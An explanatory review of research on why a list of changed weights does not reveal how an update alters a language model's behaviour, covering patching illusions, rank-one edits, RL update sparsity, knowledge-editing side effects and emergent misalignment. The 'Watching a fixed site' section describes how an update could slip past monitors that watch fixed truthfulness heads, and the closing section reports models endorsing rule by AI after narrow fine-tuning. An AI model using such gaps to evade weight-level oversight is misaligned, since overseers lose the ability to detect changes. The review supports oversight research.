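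It is also possible that the optimized edits built something new at the random heads. The simple shift relies on a difference already present in a head's outputs, whereas training can create a new effect. If so, the chosen heads could still carry information about truth that most random heads lack. But a successful edit alone does not show whether it used an existing mechanism or created one, which is another reason not to infer a location from it.

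### Sufficient, necessary and normally used

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A successful edit shows a limited kind of sufficiency, namely that changing this site in this way is enough to change the behaviour when the rest of the model is in place.

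A successful edit does not show that the site is necessary, that it is the only one that would work, or that the unedited model uses it for this behaviour. In Alpaca-7B, five heads each allowed full control on their own, so none of them is unique. Wang and Veitch did not remove heads, so they did not test whether any head is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction for activation patching, which includes causal tracing. Patching can identify a place where a behaviour can be controlled, but calling that place "the mechanism" also implies that it is necessary and unique.

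Patching in both directions can help test for sufficiency and necessity. Copying a vector from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted vector into a normal run tests whether the original is necessary to maintain it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace". An attention head passes on the information that "Nobel" came first, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone brings the behaviour back, so only the neuron passes the test for sufficiency. Corrupting the neuron, the head or the words breaks the behaviour, so all three pass the test for necessity.

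Tests for necessity can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a model may use a component but have another pathway that does the same job, so removing the component changes nothing. To show that its language neurons are necessary, *Neural FOXP2* proposes setting them to zero during the edit and checking that the gain disappears. But an edit that works through certain neurons will fail if they are held at zero, whether or not the unedited model relies on them.

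An easy edit doesn't show that the mechanism is concentrated in one place. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) covers two tasks in which a model tracks a changing state. In both, editing only one or two directions in a vector of 3,584 numbers could redirect the model. In one task, removing a single attention connection eliminated 94% of the effect, and restoring the connection brought the effect back. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and a route of four connections accounted for 68.7%.

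### Pathways that the model does not normally use

An intervention can also change a behaviour through a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

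With an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). Suppose a researcher patches in information from a run with an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The two runs differ along this direction because of the first unit. The patch spreads that difference over both units, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit from the other run would have given the same output. The researcher might conclude that the first two units carry the signal, although the network never normally uses them to carry it.

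Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. If a text introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that block so that patching along it made the model favour the wrong name. They trained another in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

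| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction cannot affect the block's output, because the block's second matrix maps it to zero. Yet most of the patch's effect depended on that part, as in the three-unit network. Patching the whole block instead slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. The researchers also found an effective direction in the MLP block after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect depended little on what the block had learned.

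In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such results should not be called illusions. They show that the test also flags the third unit in the small network, which really carries the signal. A patch along that unit gives 1.8 instead of 5 when the disconnected part is removed. They also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect large for one component, since three like it would be enough to change the answer.

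The reply shows that a large disconnected part does not prove that a direction is misleading. But the two teams agree about where GPT-2 Small handles the names. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found hardly any information about name position in the MLP blocks and traced most of it to attention in layer 8. Several kinds of evidence, including patches to the whole block and the experiment with random weights, therefore support the claim that the patch used an abnormal pathway.

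Edits to facts may work in a similar way. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is close to an intervention along a single direction in the neurons' activity. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not found them. An edit is meant to change the model, so it is fine for it to use a normally inactive pathway, but its success does not show that the fact was stored there.

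### Watching a fixed site

Suppose an overseer uses probes to find the 16 heads most closely associated with truthfulness, and checks their weights after every update. If an update changes only layers that contain none of these heads, the overseer will see no change. Wang and Veitch's results suggest that the model could still answer very differently. Their edits all made the model more truthful, and they do not report training it to be less truthful, which is what an overseer would fear. But the same method could be used with the true and false answers swapped.

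Monitoring the heads' outputs instead of their weights would catch more changes, but not all of them. A head in layer 14 receives information only from earlier layers. If an update changes only layer 20, that head's output for the same text will be exactly the same, even if the model's answer changes. A probe might still flag a false answer after the model has written it, because it was trained on finished answers. But it would be classifying the text, with its usual error rate, rather than detecting the change in the model.

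Wang and Veitch argue that monitoring truthfulness through a small set of heads would require those heads to be unique, or at least necessary. Even proof that they were necessary would apply only to the model tested. A later update could create another mechanism for the same behaviour, so anyone monitoring the model would have to retest whether the heads were necessary, or test the model's answers directly.

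## Why does a full list of changed weights not say what changed in behaviour?

The effect of an update depends on the model's input and on the weights that stayed the same, and a list of changed weights includes neither. Running the model before and after the update shows the effect on each prompt tested, but an overseer has no general way to use the list to predict the effects on other prompts.

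### The effect on one input

Let f_θ(x) be a single number that the model computes from an input x, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. For a small update Δ, calculus gives an approximation of how much that number changes:

f_{θ+Δ}(x) − f_θ(x) ≈ ∇_θ f_θ(x) · Δ

The gradient ∇_θ f_θ(x) has one entry for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that parameter increases slightly. The total effect is the sum, over all parameters, of the gradient entry times the change in that parameter.

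The diff gives Δ, but the gradient is different for every prompt. Suppose an update raises one weight by 0.001 and lowers another by 0.001. On a prompt where both gradient entries are 50, the two effects cancel. On a prompt where the entries are 50 and −50, the effects add up to 0.1, which makes the answer about 11% more likely than before. Nobody could tell from the two weight changes alone which prompts the update affects.

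The formula doesn't save the overseer any testing either. To compute a gradient, they would have to run the model forwards on the prompt and then backwards through every layer, which takes more computation than running the updated model on the same prompt.

Researchers can summarize gradients by averaging over many prompts. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, use a standard measure of this kind, the diagonal Fisher. For parameter i it is:

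F_i = average of (∂ log π_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability of an answer y to a prompt x, and the average is over prompts and the model's own answers to them. The measure is useful for predicting where training will concentrate, but it can hide rare effects. A weight with a derivative of 10 on one prompt in 10,000 and 0 on the others has a Fisher value of 0.01, the same as a weight with a derivative of 0.1 on every prompt. The first weight could be part of a trigger, and the second part of a slight general shift.

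Zhang and colleagues also explain why many changes have little visible effect. A model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter. In their example, "She drank a cup of", the words "tea" and "coffee" are both likely. A change that favoured liquids in general would raise both scores and hardly alter the choice between them. The same change could alter the answer in a text about filling a bucket, where the choice is between "water" and "sand".

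### The same change in two networks

Two very small networks show how much the effect of a weight change depends on the unchanged weights. Both take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and first compute h = Wx, where W is the identity matrix, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Network A then outputs ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2), and network B outputs ReLU(h₁ − h₂). ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0.

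Now suppose an engineer changes one weight in W from 0 to 1 in both networks, so that h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The weight diff is the same for both. The table shows each network's output before and after the change.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 |

Someone who tests each input separately, with (1, 0) and (0, 1), sees no change in either network's output and might approve the update. Adding (1, 1) to the tests reveals a change, but it is the same in both networks, which wrongly suggests that the edit has the same effect in every network. Only (0, 2) shows that the edit affects the two networks differently.

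For these two networks, algebra shows exactly what the edit did. Network A now computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), so the second input counts double. Network B now computes ReLU(x₁), so the second input no longer matters, because the connection the edit added from x₂ cancels an old one that the engineer never touched. In a language model, the corresponding expression involves billions of weights, and nobody knows how to simplify it into something a person could read.

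The networks also show that the gradient formula can fail when an edit is large enough to switch on a ReLU. On the input (1, 2), network A's output goes from 1 to 3, exactly as the formula predicts. Network B's ReLU starts well below its threshold, so the gradient is 0 and the formula predicts no change. But the edit pushes the ReLU past its threshold, and the output goes from 0 to 1.

Since the gradient depends on the surrounding weights, an update can also have a different effect once another update has altered them.

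### Rank-one updates

A rank-one update is easier to describe than most, because two vectors, a and b, contain all of it:

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a · x)b

Here x is the input vector to the matrix W. The update adds a multiple of b to the output, and the multiple depends on how well x lines up with a. The edit in the two small networks has this form, with a = (0, 1) and b = (1, 0), so it adds x₂ to h₁. The two networks differ only in how they use h₁ afterwards.

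In a language model, knowing a and b leaves two questions open. The first is which real inputs line up with a. The vector x comes from the earlier layers, so a is a direction in a space of several thousand internal dimensions, with no description of what it represents. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude. If a model's internal vectors were spread out at random, nearly every input would therefore receive a little of b, and practically none would receive a lot. Real internal vectors are not random, so some inputs may line up closely with a, but we have to run the model on texts to find out which ones.

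The change in behaviour also depends on what the later layers do with b. They may turn it into a different answer, cancel it, or use it only when some other feature is present.

If an adapter has rank above one, an engineer can replace B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix M of the right size, without changing the product BA. The individual directions in the adapter's file are therefore one choice among infinitely many that produce the same model, and an overseer who tried to interpret them one by one might be interpreting an arbitrary result of training.

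### Address and write

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026), a paper on editing facts, treats these two unknowns as separate engineering problems. An edit's address determines which internal states receive it, and its write determines what it adds to them. For example, an edit to a person's birthplace should apply to every wording of a question about where they were born, but not to questions about their employer. In an ordinary low-rank update, the address is whatever the trained vectors happen to respond to.

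Their method, also called ALOE, trains the address explicitly. It adds a set of gates to one MLP block, each paired with one edit. A gate compares the direction of the current internal state with its stored address and opens to a value between 0 and 1. Below a threshold it closes completely, so the edit adds nothing. The researchers trained each gate to open for rewordings of its request and to stay closed for prompts on other matters, including questions about a different fact concerning the same person or thing.

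The researchers put 839 edits from CounterFact into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the gates on 256 of them. The average opening was 0.860 on the original requests and 0.057 on rewordings. Across three models and three sets of facts, the edited models gave the new answer to 95.5% to 99.9% of the original requests, but only 21.7% to 47.2% of the rewordings. The researchers attribute most of the missed rewordings to the address, because a write has no effect when its gate is closed.

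The write can fail even when the address is correct, since in some cases the right gate opened and the model still gave the wrong answer. An address can also be too broad. When the researchers left out the step that sets the gates' thresholds, locality fell by 96.5 percentage points, so the edits disturbed almost all the unrelated answers they should have left alone.

This case is favourable for reading an update from its weights, because Li and colleagues designed the addresses, trained them on labelled examples, and stored them separately from the writes, with a record of which edit each address belonged to. An overseer looking at an ordinary adapter has none of that structure. Even so, Li and colleagues had to run prompts through the model to discover that the addresses missed most rewordings.

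### Why a small change can have a large effect

An overseer might ask only whether an update is too small to matter, without asking what it does. The usual measure of a matrix's size for this purpose is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's length. If a change to the first layer has a spectral norm of 0.01, it alters that layer's output by at most 0.01 for an input of length 1.

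Later layers then process the altered vector, and each can enlarge the difference. If each layer can at most double it, the upper bound for an initial difference of 0.01 is more than 10,000 after twenty layers. The output changes that much only if the difference lines up with the most sensitive direction in every layer. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives a bound of this type for changes confined to some of the layers. The bound multiplies the change in one layer by the norms of the layers that follow, so it is usually weakest for edits near the start of the network.

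When every layer changes, the bound grows in a similar way. For deep linear networks, which consist only of matrices, *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) proves that the change in output is at most:

F × [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_L) − 1]

The factor F depends on the original weights, and r₁ to r_L are the sizes of the changes relative to the layers they alter. In a network with 96 layers, as GPT-3 has, changing each layer by 1% makes the value in brackets 1.6, and changing each by 10% makes it about 9,400.

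For working transformers, such bounds can be too large to rule anything out. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. The same multiplication applies to an early weight change, because it changes the input to later layers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), a 145-million-parameter transformer trained to match an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy had a guaranteed limit of 10²⁶⁴ on this constant. Limiting the constant to 10 reduced accuracy to 21.2%.

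Better mathematics can tighten the bounds. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives bounds for single attention heads, again for changes in the input, that are typically four to twenty times tighter than those from methods that handle one operation at a time. This is a large improvement for one head, but it removes little of an excess of hundreds of orders of magnitude.

Another approach is to give up on a guarantee for all inputs. *FragileFlow* (2026) calls the layer-by-layer bound "explicit but conservative" and sets beside it a local bound for one input x, where u is the change in the weights:

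change in output ≤ ‖∇_θ f_θ(x)‖ ‖u‖ + (H/2) ‖u‖²

The first term is the largest value the gradient formula can give for an update of that size. The second bounds the formula's error, and H measures how quickly the gradient can change nearby. This bound can be much tighter, but it needs a new gradient for every input, so an overseer who uses it still has to choose the inputs.

Despite the loose bounds, size might still predict the effects of training reasonably well in practice. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* for one effect, the loss of old skills during new training. They taught a small three-layer network to recognize pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. Forgetting sometimes followed small changes but not larger ones. The summed size of all the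 weight changes predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.34, and the spectral norm with an R² of 0.58. Weighting each change by its Fisher value, calculated on the clothing pictures, also gave 0.58.

Comparing the models' outputs predicted forgetting much better. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the old and new models on the digits, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It gave an R² of 0.96 in the small network and 0.71 in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship in language models, with a correlation of 0.52, so the divergence is not a dependable gauge of forgetting either. Measuring it also requires running both models, which an overseer with only the weights of an update cannot do.

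The size of a weight change is an even poorer guide to what kind of behaviour has changed, since researchers have made models misbehave on many unrelated subjects with a tiny adapter.

### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

The list of changes would at least be shorter if most weights stayed exactly the same. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and reported that it changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights. This held across seven training algorithms and ten models, although the developers had let training change every weight. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept 86.0% of its weights after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

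The changed weights were enough to account for what the models had learned. When the researchers repeated two of the training runs with all the other weights frozen, the resulting models did at least as well as the originals on every test.

A sparse update can still be spread across the whole network. Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer and found changes in nearly all the weight matrices, in similar proportions. The exception was layer normalization, the rescaling step between components, which barely changed.

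Sparse updates also need not be simple, because a matrix can have very few non-zero entries and still have full rank. If every diagonal entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is non-zero and the rest are zero, only 0.02% of its entries are filled, yet it responds to every input direction. A rank-one update can alter every entry of a matrix that size and respond to only one direction. In the four models where the researchers measured it, the average rank of the reinforcement learning updates was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum, so an overseer cannot summarize them with a few pairs of directions.

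The list is also very long. In one model with 8 billion parameters, 81.4% stayed the same, which leaves about 1.5 billion changed parameters. The effects of those changes also depend on the 6.5 billion unchanged parameters, as in the two small networks.

### How sparse are the updates really?

Later work confirms that many stored weights don't change, but disputes how many and what the sparsity means. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In their appendix, a tolerance a thousand times stricter lowers the share of unchanged weights in one model from 80.8% to 52.5%.

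Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, where the gap between one representable number and the next depends on the number's size. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same. By this measure, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8%. Reinforcement learning therefore still changed a smaller share of the weights, but some of its updates were not very sparse.

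Rounding explains much of the pattern. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each training step, which means that nearly all of them were receiving a training signal. Yet about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values did not change at each step. A update must exceed about 1/256 of a weight to change its stored value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical step in this kind of training is about 0.000003. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy in which small steps accumulate, but the stored weight would change only after around 26 steps in the same direction.

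Shenfeld and colleagues found that when they trained in a 32-bit format, the weight changes were no longer sparse but the models performed just as well, so sparsity cannot be what makes reinforcement learning work.

If a company runs a model with rounded weights, a weight that rounds to its old value is unchanged in the model that customers use. But this gives an overseer weak evidence that the weight had nothing to do with the training, because the training update may have been too small to change the rounded value.

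Rounding is probably not the whole explanation, since a weight that training keeps pushing in one direction will eventually cross the threshold. Zhang and colleagues show that a weight's expected gradient is at most the square root of its Fisher value times a factor that depends on the training signal. If the model's answers are insensitive to a weight, training therefore pushes it only weakly. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers chose the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher values before training, froze the rest, and still obtained 85% of the improvement in mathematics that full training gave. At least on this task, learning can therefore be concentrated in a few weights, regardless of how the number format rounds the others.

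### What the position of a change reveals

Training on different subjects can change many of the same weights, which limits what an overseer can learn from where the changes fall. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting model on different mixtures of mathematics, code and other subjects. For each pair, they took the positions that had changed in at least one model and calculated the share that had changed in both. In one layer, this share was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 if the positions had been random. They conclude that the starting model largely determines where changes fall, and that the data and the training method matter much less. Because the overlap is far from complete, the positions may still carry some information about the training, but nobody could tell what subjects a model was trained on from the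 positions that changed in all five.

Models can also learn the same skill through different weights. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a randomly chosen 1% of a model's weights, and repeated this with 20 different random choices. Nearly all the resulting models matched or beat a model with all its weights trained, at mathematics or at sorting names. Any two of the random sets had almost no weights in common. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers used a learning rate a hundred times higher than for training all the weights.

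Other experiments suggest that the choice of weights matters more than this. Zhang and colleagues found that weights with high Fisher values did substantially better than random sets of the same size. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) covers a related method, in which a model learns from a teacher's judgement of the model's own answers. Retraining only the weights that had changed in a full run gave a peak accuracy of 35.1% on one set of reasoning problems, compared with 35.5% for full training and 32.9% for an equally large random set. The random set still did fairly well, so even here the changed weights were one of several sets that could have been trained to give the model much of the same skill.

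Two updates can also change many of the same weights and still have little in common numerically. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changes in two models trained by reinforcement learning for the same task were almost perpendicular in every layer. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two runs can change the same weight by different amounts or in opposite directions. An overseer comparing a new diff with one from a familiar update could find no numerical resemblance, even though both models had learned the same task.

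Adewuyi and colleagues offer an explanation based on which directions of weight change affect a model's answers. By the gradient formula, any part of an update that is perpendicular to the gradient for an input has no effect on the model's answer to that input, to a first approximation. They found that about 44 directions accounted for nearly all the variation in the gradients of a 490-million-parameter model on the name-sorting task. Because there are so few directions, adjusting a random 1% of the weights can produce almost any change the task requires.

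Keeping only the part of a diff that lies along the 44 sensitive directions would shorten the list, but it could discard changes that matter a great deal for tasks other than sorting names. The directions came from prompts about that task, and other prompts have different gradients.

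## How far can the effects of a small update spread?

A change to one matrix, or a single rank-1 adapter, can alter a model's answers on subjects unrelated to the update. Edits to single facts are a good place to start measuring this, because people can agree in advance which other answers should change and which should not.

### Facts that depend on one another

If an engineer edits a model so that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain, the model should also change its answer about the league he plays in, but not about when he was born. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on facts about popular subjects. Each edit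 comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL after edits by ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the edit. The percentages include only successful edits and questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. The examples use a hypothetical edit that gives the singer Prince a new sibling.

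| Kind of question | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Chain through the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Chain through the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Fact that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

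The first three rows show edits that spread too little. MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues released the same year, focuses on chained questions of this kind. The last row shows edits that spread too far, since the model answered these questions correctly before the edit and the edit was no reason for the answers to change.

Cohen and colleagues also read through 200 failures for each of several models. After ROME edits to LLaMA-7B, the model kept its old answer in only 20.5% of these failures. In 45% it avoided answering, for example by calling the matter unknown, and in 34.5% it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. The share of old answers is low partly because the test counts keeping the old answer as a success wherever nothing should change. Still, in many of these failures the edit had changed the model's answer in the wrong way rather than leaving it unchanged.

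The models could work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt instead of edited into the weights. With a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question, the unedited LLaMA-7B scored 29 points higher on average than it did after ROME edits. The weakness therefore lies partly in how the edit stores the fact, not only in the model's reasoning.

Published editing methods for ordinary language models improve performance by less than three percentage points on reverse questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) partly explains why. An ordinary model reads from left to right, so at the subject's name it has not yet seen what the question asks about the subject. Methods such as ROME attach the new fact to that name, which a reverse question never contains. Diffusion models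 read in both directions, and the researchers fitted an edit in one to several partly hidden versions of the same sentence, including some that hid the subject. Correct answers to reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA, and the edit still used only the early MLP blocks. How far an edit reaches therefore depends partly on which inputs the engineer fitted it to.

Nobody can list every other fact that an edit might change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted changes follow correlations among the model's internal vectors, which need not match what people consider related. The RippleEdits benchmark covers only facts within two steps of the edit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not detect whether editing the capital of France also changed the model's answer for the population of Poland.

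### One edit that breaks a model

In some older models, a single edit could damage almost everything the model did. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. After the edit, the model could no longer write coherent text.

To look for more such cases, they edited one CounterFact statement at a time, starting from the original model each time, and measured the edited model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

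perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. They found 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. In the worst case for Llama-2, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751, and the model's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 78.5% to 50.9%, about chance level.

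Each of these edits was a rank-one update to a single matrix, like the harmless ones. The harm was also hard to predict from the edits' content. Moving Clint Murchison, Jr. from Dallas to Lyon broke Llama-2, whereas changing Jon Larsen's music from jazz to opera was safe. In the two GPT models, most of the dangerous edits had a single common word as their subject, at the start of the prompt. In Llama-2, their subjects' names usually ended in a full stop.

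The size of the change was a warning sign here. Yang and colleagues compared a collapsed Llama-2 with a stable edited one and found that the collapsed model's weights had changed much more. They compared only two models this way and left the cause for later work. But an overseer with a set of harmless ROME edits for comparison might have noticed that this edit was unusually large, even without knowing what it did.

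A series of edits is more likely to make a model collapse than a single edit. The researchers gathered 107 statements that had each caused a collapse in at least one model and applied them as edits, one after another. Nearly every combination of model and editing method collapsed within 60 edits. GPT-2 XL did not collapse when edited with MEMIT, but only 23 of the 107 edits worked.

### Long runs of edits

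AlphaEdit, a method that Fang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to rule out this kind of damage mathematically. It collects the keys of facts that should stay the same and calculates a matrix P that maps them to zero. It then allows only changes of the form ΔP to the weight matrix W. For any preserved key k:

(W + ΔP)k = Wk + Δ(Pk) = Wk

The matrix therefore gives the same output for k however large Δ is. This is a stronger guarantee than ROME's, which is only that the disturbance is small. But it holds only for the sampled keys, and only approximately, because the method treats those keys' very small components in some directions as zero.

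Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran AlphaEdit with its original code and extended the run from 3,000 edits to 10,000. The table gives two of their measures for CounterFact. "Edited" is how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one, and "similar" is how often it still preferred the true answer for similar, unedited subjects.

| Number of edits | Llama-3-8B, edited | Llama-3-8B, similar | GPT-J, edited | GPT-J, similar |
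|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

The figures for 2,000 edits closely match those in the original paper. The edits already had side effects at that point, with Llama-3-8B losing about 20 percentage points on similar subjects. At 5,000 edits, both models chose between the old and new answers at about chance level.

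GPT-J's later recovery is odd, because the model with 10,000 edits also contains the first 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the model had really recovered or the evaluation was faulty, so the exact point of failure is uncertain. Other tests give better evidence of lasting damage in Llama-3-8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by the end of the run. It also did worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. The edits all concerned ordinary facts, so a developer making them would have had no particular reason to retest refusals. GPT-J declined much less on most of these tests.

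Among newer models, the method succeeded on Qwen2.5-3B, but the edited Gemma-2-2B preferred the new answer only 45% of the time. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a rescaling step after Gemma-2's MLP blocks, which the formula does not account for. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when their scores on the standard editing tests matched the published ones. A fault in the text-generation code explained some of the incoherence seen before editing, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text after that code was replaced. The researchers could not establish whether the edits or the software were responsible.

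### What locality tests miss

A standard test of edit locality might miss even a total collapse of the model. Yang and colleagues describe an edit to GPT-2 XL that changed a product's manufacturer from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model had a perfect locality score of 1 but a perplexity of 6,275. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University's headquarters to Toronto, scored 0 on locality but left the model's perplexity unchanged.

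Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined the two common kinds of test for whether an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged. One compares the model's answer to an unrelated question with a fixed text. The other checks whether the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the new answer from the edit. Suppose an edit moves Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The second test might then use a question about where Mike, who also works in Illinois, is employed. The edited model can pass even if it now answers Stanford, as long as it gives Illinois a higher probability than Massachusetts. The scores for similar subjects in the ROME and AlphaEdit experiments come from this kind of comparison.

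Tests with fixed answers can also mislead, because they may include questions the model could not answer correctly before the edit. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a widely used dataset, and its answers agreed with the dataset's on only about 33% of them. On the other 67%, the test cannot measure whether an edit preserved the model's knowledge, because the model did not have that knowledge. The model still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right on those questions when given the preceding tokens of the correct answer, since some tokens are easy to guess from the ones before them, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts".

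They instead ran the original and edited models on the same unrelated questions and counted how often the most likely next token stayed the same. The table shows the results for three methods, each of which made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct using ZsRE. The standard score is the share of answer tokens the model got right.

| Model | Standard locality score | Most likely token unchanged |
|---|---|---|
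| Before editing | 38.6% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 48.0% | 13.8% |

The direct comparison shows that AdaEdit changed the most likely next token on 86% of the questions it should not have affected. The standard score suggests that all three methods improved the model on these questions, and AdaEdit scored best. The differences were smaller on CounterFact, where MEMIT lowered the standard score from 89.3% to 87.7% and changed the most likely token on 23.2% of questions.

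The direct comparison probably overstates the loss of knowledge. If a model begins its answer with "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts", the test counts a change even though the answer is still right. Liu and colleagues compared only the first token after each question, which they acknowledge leaves out much of what a model writes. But their measure shows how much an update has disturbed a model's outputs, which the older scores can miss.

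Both approaches depend on which questions are asked. Yang and colleagues cite work by Hoelscher-Obermaier and others, who added text about the edited fact to unrelated prompts and found that the models' answers shifted towards the edit. Without the added text, the same questions could have made the edit look local.

### From bad advice to general misconduct

The effects of training on a narrow set of examples can spread further than those of editing a fact. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also began to endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny when answering unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means that the model's answers conflict with human values, for example by recommending harm. Training on matched control data did not produce the effect.

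Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter. They released training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, along with cleaned-up versions of two older sets. A matched set of good medical advice serves as a control that separates the effect of harmful advice from the effect of training on medical questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) uses these two medical sets, with 7,049 examples, for the same comparison.

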